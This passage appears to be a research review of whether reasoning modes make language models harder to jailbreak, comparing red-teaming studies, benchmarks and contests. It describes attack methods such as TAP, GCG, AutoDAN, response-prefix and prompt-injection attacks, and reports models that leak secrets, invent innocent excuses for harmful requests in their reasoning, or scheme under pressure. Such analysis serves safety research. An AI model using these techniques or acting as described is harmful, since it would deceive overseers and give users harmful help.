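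The GPT models' weak results depend partly on the setup. OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message, but Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI used only the system message for the comparison. When it added the developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's exceeded 0.98. A chat model that scored poorly in the comparison could therefore do much better in the setup customers would use.

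Far-fetched excuses, such as a prize that lets the tutor break the rules, mostly failed. Calm, believable ones worked better, especially if they invoked authority. Of the two best models, o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority and kindness, while Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed.

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are different models, and in Anthropic's own jailbreak tests Sonnet 4 was the more robust of the two even with thinking off. The comparison therefore doesn't show that thinking made Claude worse at this task.

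Suppose Sonnet 4 without thinking resists 90% of the tutor prompts and Opus 4 with thinking resists 60%. If Opus 4 without thinking would have resisted 40%, thinking helped it by 20 percentage points, but if it would have resisted 75%, thinking hurt it by 15. The 30-point gap between the two models is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether thinking helped or hurt.

OpenAI's summary states that in one jailbreak scenario, Claude models did better with reasoning disabled than with it enabled, which hints at a comparison within the same model. The scenario must be the tutor test, since the other one in the summary is clearly StrongREJECT. OpenAI also refers to seven models in the tutor test although the exercise covered six, so it probably counted one Claude model twice, once with reasoning and once without. But the detailed discussion compares only Sonnet 4 without reasoning and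 Opus 4 with it, and doesn't give scores for any one model in both modes.

Opus 4 did worse with thinking on than off in tests of scheming, meaning deceptive or sabotaging behaviour under pressure. This is the write-up's clearest comparison of the same model with and without thinking, though these weren't jailbreak tests either.

In one conversation from another OpenAI test, reasoning gave Opus 4 the chance to notice an attack, which is the usual argument for reasoning, but the model still failed to resist it. Opus 4 had to keep a password secret, and a user tried to trick it into repeating its instructions. In its chain of thought, it identified the trick and decided not to reveal anything. It then quoted the password while explaining to the user how it would handle the message.

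### What Anthropic found

In its half of the exercise, Anthropic tested how OpenAI's models behaved in simulated settings, including whether they would cooperate with a user who wanted to misuse them. That misuse test is closer to a plain harmful request than to a jailbreak.

OpenAI cited Anthropic's results as outside evidence that its reasoning models are strong. The results support this for o3. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes o3 as better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

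o4-mini, one of OpenAI's two reasoning models, doesn't fit the pattern of reasoning models resisting jailbreaks better than chat models. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, groups it with the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as models that behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, particularly in cooperating with harmful requests. VentureBeat, however, listed o4-mini among the reasoning models that resist jailbreaks, in contrast to chat models such as GPT-4.1.

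## Thinking switched on and off in the same model

OpenAI's tutor test compared two different Claude models, so it couldn't show how thinking affected either one. Running the same attack on one model with thinking on and then off avoids this problem, because the weights and safety training stay the same.

### What the switch leaves out

An on-off test misses whatever the model learned from being trained to reason, because the model uses the same weights in both settings.

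Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests to a company's old chat model. On the company's new model, it succeeds on 30% with thinking off and 20% with thinking on. The on-off test shows a drop of 10 percentage points, but a customer who switched from the old model to the new one with thinking on would see a drop of 40. Training the new model to reason could account for anywhere from none to all of the other 30 points.

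Turning thinking off may not completely stop the reasoning either. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared released models that offer both modes with an ordinary chat model. With thinking off, the dual-mode models still gave longer answers than the chat model and still used some of the reflective words typical of a chain of thought. If models still reason with thinking off, comparing the two modes will understate how much thinking helps or hurts.

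Thinking can't be fully switched off in some models. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that shop and book travel for users, left Gemini 3 Flash out of its comparison of thinking on and off because the model may reason even at its minimal setting.

### The TEMPEST replication

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports the largest benefit from thinking. TEMPEST is an automated, multi-turn attack in which an attacker model holds parallel conversations with the target, drops the ones that go badly and changes tactics when the target resists.

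Young ran TEMPEST on ten models from eight companies. The study's "1,000 harmful behaviors" are 100 JailbreakBench requests, each tried on all ten models. Each attack used up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns. Of the study's about 97,500 queries, 31,208 went to the models under attack and the rest went to the attacker and the judge.

TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking. The 55-point gap (95% interval 44 to 64) is far too large to be due to chance.

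This result belongs with comparisons of reasoning and chat models that have different weights. Young describes the two as one model in two modes, with the same parameters and training data. But according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company trained Kimi K2 further to reason and use tools, and also compressed the weights. Any safety training that Moonshot added could explain part or all of the gain.

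Young accessed both models through Ollama's cloud but couldn't tell whether a provider had put a safety filter in front of either one.

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the answers, counting an answer as a jailbreak only if it scored 10 out of 10 for harm. In a sample of 500 conversations, its judgments matched those of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 in 78.8% of cases. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, only DeepSeek rated the answer harmful. The success rates may be somewhat too high, but such errors probably don't explain the 55-point gap.

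The query counts are more puzzling. The attacker sent Kimi K2 Thinking about 28 prompts per request, compared with about 80 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Yet TEMPEST failed on 58% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking and only 27% of requests to GPT-OSS. A success ends the search, so one would expect more queries where more attacks fail.

TEMPEST drops conversations that score badly, so firm refusals from the start could explain the low count. Errors or empty answers could also explain it, and the totals don't show which occurred. If something other than refusals ended the search early, 42% understates what the attack can do.

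The study also shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance. 96% of the attacks succeeded against Cogito 2.1, the only other model that Young labels as a reasoning model.

### The Cost of Thinking

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) concluded the opposite, that thinking makes models easier to jailbreak. Six of the study's nine comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model. Four of these use small open Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other two use closed models, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Yang tested no Claude or OpenAI models.

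All four attacks are general and don't target the chain of thought. GCG adds a computer-generated suffix to the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. ICA shows the model an example of a compliant answer, and Virtual Context makes part of the user's message look like the model's own writing. Three language models judged each answer, which counted as harmful only if all three judged it harmful.

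The table gives success rates on AdvBench requests in percent, first with thinking off and then with it on:

| Model | GCG | ICA | AutoDAN | Virtual Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.3 → 90.2 | 95.0 → 97.3 | 82.9 → 97.1 | 78.7 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 → 33.3 | 75.6 → 55.2 | 91.9 → 98.1 | 10.8 → 13.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 → 6.2 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 49.2 → 70.8 | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8 → 9.2 | 0.2 → 3.3 | 22.9 → 40.2 | 0.4 → 2.1 |
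| Qwen-Plus | 0.0 → 9.0 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 38.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Doubao | 4.1 → 8.2 | 0.0 → 5.0 | 21.7 → 30.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Yang also ran the attacks on HarmBench. Across both sets of requests, thinking raised the attacks' success rate in 37 of 44 comparisons, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 3. This count leaves out AutoDAN on HarmBench for the four small Qwen3 models, because those figures repeat the AdvBench ones, apparently by mistake. The 44 comparisons reuse the same requests and closely related models, so they provide less evidence than 44 separate tests would.

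The remaining three comparisons are between DeepSeek reasoning models and chat models with different weights, so they don't show the effect of switching thinking on or off in the same model. They include the study's largest gap, in which Virtual Context succeeded on 6.5% of AdvBench requests to a small Qwen chat model and 92.0% of requests to a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size.

The evidence for the closed models is weaker than for the open ones. Yang attacked the closed models only with prompts that had already succeeded on the open models. The published rates are consistent with about 120 prompts per attack, a sample small enough that the fall in AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen-Plus and its rise on Doubao could both be chance.

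The choice of prompts may also have biased the comparison. If most of the successful prompts came from open models with thinking on, Yang had selected prompts that work on thinking models. An attacker who adapted the prompts to each mode of Qwen-Plus might find a different gap between the two modes.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a public competition

The largest outside comparison of one Claude model in both modes comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 anonymous AI agents in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives these totals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

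| Thinking | Successful attacks | Chats | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | 1,636 | 112,513 | 1.45% |
| Off | 1,942 | 120,639 | 1.61% |

With thinking on, the rate was about a tenth lower. The 0.16-point difference would be statistically significant if the chats were independent (95% interval 0.06 to 0.26), but they weren't, because the same people attacked both versions and reused what worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the contest, calls the improvement "marginal".

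Contestants had one success per 69 chats with thinking on and one per 62 with it off, but these rates are a weak guide to automated attacks. PAIR gives every model the same requests and the same limit on tries, whereas contestants chose what to attack and when to stop. They also had little reason to repeat a success, because each person could get credit only once per scenario and model. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how long people kept trying.

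Sharing attacks between the two versions probably narrowed the gap too. The paper found that models from the same developer tend to have the same weaknesses, so a prompt that worked on one version of Claude was a natural thing to try on the other. Many of the scenarios involved data leaks or misuse of an agent's tools, which aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense.

Thinking made little difference to the best attackers. In three of the four weekly rounds, someone broke every scenario on the thinking version before anyone did so on the non-thinking version, though in one of those rounds the gap was only a minute. In the last round, breaking every scenario took eight hours longer on the thinking version.

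The same leaderboard gives little support to OpenAI's claim. The attack success rate was 2.42% for GPT-4o, 2.55% for o1 and 4.23% for o3-mini. The rate for o3-mini was no lower when it was set to reason harder (4.74%).

### Other paired runs on Claude

Later tests of Claude mostly favor thinking, but few of them measure jailbreaks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that adapts to the model. Shade used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads while working. These are the success rates without extra safeguards:

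| Model | Thinking | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | on | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | off | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | on | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | off | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

Thinking halved the success rate of single attack attempts on Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, but the advantage disappeared after 200 attempts. The most striking result, Opus 4.5's 0% against 28.6%, could be chance, because the percentages fit 14 computer-use scenarios, which makes the comparison 0 scenarios against 4.

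*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) reports a larger independent test by researchers from the security company Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities. They collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game, kept the 210 strongest, and replayed them against 34 models, with reasoning both on and off where it could be switched.

Most models did better with reasoning on. The three most secure entries were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Getting around content rules was only one of the attacks' goals, which also included stealing data and misusing tools. Bazinska and colleagues point out that their finding on reasoning contradicts the paper about the Gray Swan contest. One possible reason is that they sent every model the same attacks the same number of times, while the contestants could adapt their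 attacks.

*Risky-Bench* found that thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 8 points when attackers planted false records in the agent's memory, but raised it when they tampered with the agent's built-in instructions.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the only outside test here that used jailbreaks in the narrow sense, and its result was also mixed. It found that thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more resistant to requests with simple disguises but more vulnerable to requests with complex ones, probably because thinking let it decode more of them.

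None of these groups ran PAIR or TAP on a Claude model with thinking both on and off, so they didn't directly check Anthropic's own jailbreak results. In those results, thinking cut the best score by a factor of three to eight.

### Why the results disagree

Young suggests that thinking helps against general attacks but hurts against attacks that exploit the chain of thought. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result for complex disguises fits this idea, but Yang's results don't, because all four of Yang's attacks are general and thinking still made most models easier to jailbreak. Yang's attacks also used a single turn, whereas TEMPEST used several, but nobody ran both kinds on the same pair of models.

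Differences between the models seem to matter more. *Risky-Bench* ran the same attacks on several models. When the user gave the agent malicious instructions, thinking lowered the attack success rate on Kimi K2 by 8, 16 and 2 points in the three settings tested. On Qwen-Plus, it raised the rate by 30, 28 and 14 points. These directions match Young's result for Kimi and most of Yang's results for Qwen-Plus, even though the attacks and judges were different.

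A likely reason is that some developers train their models to consider safety while reasoning, and others do so less or not at all. Yang searched the chains of thought for explicit safety checks and found them in 0% of Qwen3's and 0.28% of the closed models'. Yang then started the reasoning with a sentence instructing the model to first check whether the request was safe. The share of chains with explicit checks rose to 69% for Qwen3 and 55% for the closed models, and AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen3 8B fell from 40.2% to zero.

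A model that doesn't think about safety can use its chain of thought to work out a harmful answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to recall the safety rules as they reason, so thinking should help those models more. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying the safety training alone. The inserted sentence may also make models refuse harmless requests, which Yang's two benchmarks don't measure.

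Model size may also matter. The only two models that did worse with reasoning in Bazinska and colleagues' test were very small versions of Gemini and GPT-5, and four of Yang's six switchable models are small. But Qwen-Plus, Alibaba's commercial model, also did worse with thinking on, so size probably isn't the whole explanation.

Yang's judges may have exaggerated the harm from thinking. Their instructions include a sample harmful answer with its chain of thought, which suggests that they read the reasoning as well as the final answer. A model that described a crime in its reasoning and then refused could have counted as jailbroken, an error that could not occur with thinking off because there was no reasoning to misread.

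A judge that misread the reasoning could explain many of the small increases, such as GCG's rise from 0% to 9% on Qwen-Plus, which comes from about 11 answers. It is less likely to explain AutoDAN's rise from 49.2% to 70.8% on Qwen3 4B, which comes from about 112 more requests. It is also less likely to explain Qwen-Plus's poor results in *Risky-Bench*, where success could also mean an action such as an unauthorized payment. Regrading only the final answers in Yang's data would show how much of the effect remains.

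If the scored responses included the reasoning, that would also undermine Yang's claim that models often know a request is harmful and answer anyway. Yang bases this claim on finding phrases from a list of refusals in about 80% of the harmful responses. But the list includes common words such as "never", "illegal" and "is not", which are likely to appear in any long chain of thought about a harmful request.

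Yang also found that harmful answers came with longer chains of thought. The length could be a result of complying rather than a cause, since planning a detailed answer takes more text than deciding to refuse. OpenAI's compute study found a similar pattern in o1-preview and o1-mini, even though more reasoning helped those models on average.

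## Open-weight models compared with their chat counterparts

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and train further. Testers who run one locally know that no hidden filter is blocking prompts and that the version won't change between runs, which they couldn't know with o1 or o3-mini. Researchers can also add reasoning training to a chat model and see how its refusals change. Open models are therefore the best way to test whether reasoning training by itself makes a model harder to jailbreak, and mostly it doesn't.

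### Three pairs of models and 35 attacks

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three chat models. It paired DeepSeek R1 with V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team used garak, a security testing tool that sends a model scripted attacks, called probes, and checks the answers automatically. The team ran 35 probes in seven categories and sampled each one three times.

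On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the chat models. The paper concludes that reasoning models are slightly more robust overall, but the result depends on the mix of probes:

| Category | Probes | Chat models | Reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play ("Do Anything Now") | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
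| TAP | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (hostile web page code) | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |

If each of the seven categories counts equally, the order reverses, with about 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the chat models. These averages are calculated from the paper's table and are not published results. Equal weighting isn't obviously better, since it makes one TAP probe count as much as 17 role-play probes. But the 3-point lead is weak evidence of a difference, because it disappears under another reasonable weighting.

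The reasoning models did worse than the chat models on role-play, suffixes and TAP, the three categories closest to jailbreaking. With the 19 probes in those categories weighted equally, attacks succeeded about 42% of the time against the reasoning models and 36% against the chat models. The reasoning models' overall lead comes from web page code, malware requests and prompt injection, which aren't about jailbreaks.

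The averages also hide large differences between the pairs. These are the success rates for the jailbreak categories, first on the chat model and then on the reasoning model:

| Pair | Role-play | Suffix | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 26.0% → 26.2% | 0% → 47.4% | 3.7% → 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder → QwQ | 26.1% → 31.3% | 0% → 42.3% | 40.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 → Nemotron | 59.6% → 65.9% | 23.1% → 0% | 48.1% → 25.9% |

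Every TAP figure is a multiple of 1/27, which would fit nine prompts sent three times each. A live TAP search stops when it succeeds, so it would be unlikely to make the same number of attempts on all six models. So Garak probably replayed prompts prepared in advance, which would make this a transfer attack and a weaker test than the one the Pennsylvania and Cisco team ran on o1-preview.

If there were nine prompts, only one of them ever worked on V3, while at least eight worked on R1, and that difference isn't due to chance. The Llama pair's improvement, from 13 successful jailbreaks in 27 attempts to 7, could be due to chance.

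The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. Nemotron is smaller than Llama 3.3 and comes from another company, where Galinkin works. Qwen2.5-Coder, unlike QwQ, specialises in programming. R1 and V3 are the same size, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own report, DeepSeek trained each separately from an unfinished model called V3-Base. Their safety training may therefore have been quite different.

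### DeepSeek R1 against V3

DeepSeek tested both models itself. Its staff wrote 1,120 safety questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them at random with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The table leaves out DeepSeek's optional safety filter:

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
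| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 (chat) | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

With the same jailbreaks and the same judge, OpenAI's reasoning model gave unsafe answers 2.5 times less often than its chat model, while DeepSeek's reasoning model gave them 2.4 times more often than its chat model. If reasoning training alone made models robust, both companies' reasoning models should have given fewer unsafe answers.

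DeepSeek's comparison of o1 and GPT-4o also supports OpenAI's claim, and DeepSeek is a competitor with no reason to favor o1. But DeepSeek could only test OpenAI's models with any filters OpenAI applied. It suspected that a strict filter caused many of o1's refusals, since o1 refused even half of the plain questions. Some of o1's advantage may therefore come from the filter.

Other tests of DeepSeek's models are less one-sided. On the public jailbreak set that Zhou and colleagues used, R1 did better than V3, though that set may include harmless prompts. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tried 96 jailbreak prompts on later versions of both models and on V3.1, which can switch thinking on and off:

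| Jailbreak test | Chat model | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own templates, V3 and R1 | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, V3 and R1 | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| FlagEval, V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| FlagEval, V3.1 with thinking off and on | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The 27-point gap between V3-0324 and R1-0528 is too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap for V3.1 could be. A later reasoning model from DeepSeek could thus be safer than its chat counterpart, at least on one small set of prompts. It isn't clear what DeepSeek changed in between. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3 and attributed this to R1's lack of extensive safety training. DeepSeek may have done more safety training for the later version.

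R1-0528 was still much easier to jailbreak than US reference models. NIST, the US government's standards agency, found in *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. The US models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. They can all reason too, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the gap.

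### Adding reasoning training to one model

A cleaner test is to take a chat model that refuses harmful requests, train it to reason about maths or code, and test it again.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared a range of open reasoning models with the models they were built from, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. The original models answered fewer than 5% of the requests harmfully, while the reasoning versions answered 60% to 95% harmfully. The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same for both sets of models.

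The models could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked to classify them. But in their chains of thought they often invented an innocent explanation, for example that someone asking how to steal customers' credit card details must be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in a substantial share of the harmful answers. They found nothing in the training data they checked that would teach a model to invent such explanations.

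Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse more than 95% of harmful requests without losing its reasoning ability.

The method of reasoning training also matters. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by another model or a person. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it writes its own and gets a reward when the final answer is right. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning leaves safety intact. In their tests, the average harmfulness rate rose by 25 percentage points after supervised training and fell by 3 after reinforcement learning.

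They support this with a proof. Call a possible path through an answer *r*, and let *g(r)* be the chance that it leads to a correct result. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model ideally ends at

p_new(r) ∝ p_old(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

Training makes paths that earn more reward more likely. If a path's chance of being correct is unrelated to its chance of being safe, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. The proof is sound given its assumptions, but it treats every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it on maths can change how it responds to a request for a weapon.

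The data in the same paper suggest that this does happen a little. On its largest set, 1,000 plain harmful requests, four of the six models trained by reinforcement learning became more harmful. The two that improved both started from a maths model that had answered 63% of the requests harmfully, so they had plenty of room to improve. The best comparison starts from a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that was already fairly safe:

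| Training added to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 15.7% |
| Supervised reasoning training (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| Supervised reasoning training (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning did far less damage than supervised training, but it didn't make this model any safer. Yong and Bach also saw self-jailbreaking in models that had received only reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues stopped their training early, which may have limited the damage.

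A broader audit, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), also found that reasoning models were less safe than matched chat models, with an average safety score on adversarial prompts of 20% compared with 80%. That result covers only distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger reasoning model's output, so it offers little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

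OpenAI trains its o-series by reinforcement learning, so the milder results are more relevant to o1. Even these provide no evidence that learning to reason about maths produces a safety gain like the one between GPT-4o and o1.

### Making open models reason longer

OpenAI's compute study found that more reasoning generally helped o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, Phi-4-reasoning and distilled versions of R1.

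The researchers controlled the length of the chain of thought, setting limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, they inserted text that made it answer immediately. If it was about to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue.

The models faced three tasks:

- **Prompt injection:** A document contained an unrelated instruction, which the model had to ignore (500 prompts).
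- **Prompt extraction:** A user tried to get the model to reveal a secret from its instructions (570 prompts).
- **Harmful requests:** A user asked directly for something harmful, without a jailbreak (450 prompts).

Longer reasoning helped with the two tasks in which the prompt stated what to protect. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's rate of resisting prompt injections rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its rate of resisting extraction attempts rose from about 60% to 80%. The extra reasoning had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every limit.

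Wu and colleagues confirmed OpenAI's finding for prompt injection, but not for anything close to a jailbreak. They suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous and that more reasoning can't resolve the ambiguity. It may also matter that the model had an explicit rule to check in the other two tasks, whereas it had to recall its own rules when given a harmful request. OpenAI trained o1 to do this, but most of these open models had no such training.

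The results reversed when the team scored the chain of thought instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its resistance to extraction fell by about 60 percentage points, and the models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points.

Some of this follows from probability. If each token has a chance *p* of being something the attacker wants, the chance that at least one appears in a chain of *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^L. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but a longer chain still gives more chances for a leak.

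How much a failure in the reasoning matters depends on the attack. In the prompt injection task, a model could be marked as failing because it worked out the answer to the planted question in its reasoning, even if it correctly left that answer out of its reply. This would do no harm. But a leaked secret is a real failure wherever it appears, and so are usable instructions for a crime. In DeepSeek's own results, R1's safety score on HarmBench was 58 when only the final answer counted and 35 when the reasoning counted too. The lower score is more realistic because anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning.

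Hiding the chain of thought doesn't remove the risk completely. Some models call outside tools while they reason, and an attacker who triggers a harmful call doesn't need to see the text around it. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 750 prompts. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all the attacks when limited to 100 tokens and about 87% when limited to 8,000. Participants in a public contest also extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

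### Does reasoning help most where a model is already robust?

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) to explain why extra reasoning helps in some cases and not in others. Under this hypothesis, a model resists an attack by following a rule, such as ignoring text inside an image, and reasoning helps it follow that rule. But the model must first understand the input well enough to apply the rule. If the attack makes it misunderstand the input, more reasoning only builds on the mistake. The hypothesis therefore predicts that reasoning helps more when the training data resembled the attacked input.

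The key experiment used a model that combines OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b with a vision encoder, which turns images into a form the language model can use. The task was to identify objects in images altered slightly to fool AI models. As released, the model gained little from longer reasoning. The team then retrained only the vision encoder to handle altered images, after which longer reasoning improved accuracy significantly. In one example, a picture of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the insect's snout. The original model's reasoning contained four mentions and described the snout as absent, and its answer was wrong.

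This is a good design because the language model stayed the same and only its resistance to the attack changed. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. On 200 altered images, asking three smaller models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for the least robust model, from 56% to 65.5% for the middle one and from 62% to 73% for the most robust. The gains rise with robustness, as predicted, but the largest gain exceeds the smallest by only nine images.

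These are image attacks, so they are relevant to jailbreaks only by analogy. In text, safety training would take the place of the retrained encoder by teaching a model to recognise disguised harmful requests, which it could then reason about. That fits OpenAI's account of how deliberative alignment works in o1, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with text jailbreaks.

### What newer open models add

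Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei published the largest comparison of open models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, in January 2026. They tested 32 models from 13 families with 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, all reasoning models. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning makes models significantly safer.

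The ranking is weaker evidence for that than it seems. For each model and set of requests, it counts only the most successful of several added attacks. The most successful was usually the response prefix attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Reasoning helps against this attack because a model that thinks first can notice that something is wrong and recover. On one set of requests, the strongest version of the attack never worked on gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning on, but worked 35% of the time with its reasoning skipped. Anyone can run this attack on an open model, but many commercial services don't let users write the start of an answer.

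The same study reports the opposite for ordinary jailbreaks. Where a developer had trained separate chat and reasoning versions from one base model, the reasoning version was generally easier to jailbreak. Models also tended to be less safe after distillation. One attack adds a misleading line of reasoning to the end of the prompt, and its success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation from R1.

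An answer counted as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final reply was harmful, so the scoring was stricter for reasoning models. For four models that can switch thinking on and off, the average attack success rate on one set was 16.3% with thinking and 9.3% without. The rate with thinking drops to 10.8% when only the final replies are counted, so most of the gap comes from what the models wrote while thinking.

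These four models don't fit a simple version of the RICH hypothesis either. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the least safe of them without thinking and the only one that thinking made safer. The three Qwen3 models were safer without thinking, but thinking made them less safe. How a model uses its reasoning seems to matter more than how safe it is without reasoning.

The two gpt-oss models show that an open reasoning model can be very hard to jailbreak. But OpenAI has released no chat model trained from the same base, so the gpt-oss models' high rank can't show how much of their safety comes from reasoning.

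### Crediting reasoning or safety training for o1's gain

A direct way to separate the effects of reasoning and safety training is to add only safety training to an existing reasoning model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) did this by training models to process a disguised request in much the same way as the plain one. After the training, the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates on test requests fell from 62.6% to 0% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 1% for Phi-4-reasoning.

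The result held against a much stronger attack. Before the safety training, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak Phi-4-reasoning succeeded 97% of the time. A new attacker trained from scratch against the safety-trained model never succeeded. Both versions of Phi-4-reasoning could reason, so the whole improvement came from the safety training.

The results from open models make it unlikely that reasoning training alone made o1 more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-4o. Adding reasoning training to a safe chat model usually made it less safe, and DeepSeek's first reasoning model was far easier to jailbreak than o1. Safety training can produce changes as large as the one OpenAI reported, sometimes from a few dozen examples.

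Reasoning may still have contributed. Reasoning and safety training may work only in combination, as OpenAI argues, and the 50 examples that repaired Yong and Bach's model were examples of reasoning about safety.

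## Leaderboards and repeat tests of newer models, 2026

By 2026 most testers had switched from o1 and o3-mini to newer models. Several of the new studies are large, and in some, testers ran the same attacks on older chat models and on the reasoning models that replaced them. These comparisons could show whether the gain OpenAI reported has carried over to later models.

### Old and new models in aiXamine

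*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy and published the results in August. Three of its 46 tests use known jailbreaks. One is PAIR, another uses ten kinds of fixed template, and the third hides the request in codes such as Base64. The scores give the percentage of attacks that a model resisted.

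The names in the published ranking are easy to misread, because several of them stand for a developer's smaller model. "GPT-5", for example, is GPT-5 mini:

| Name in the ranking | Model tested | PAIR | Fixed templates | Codes |
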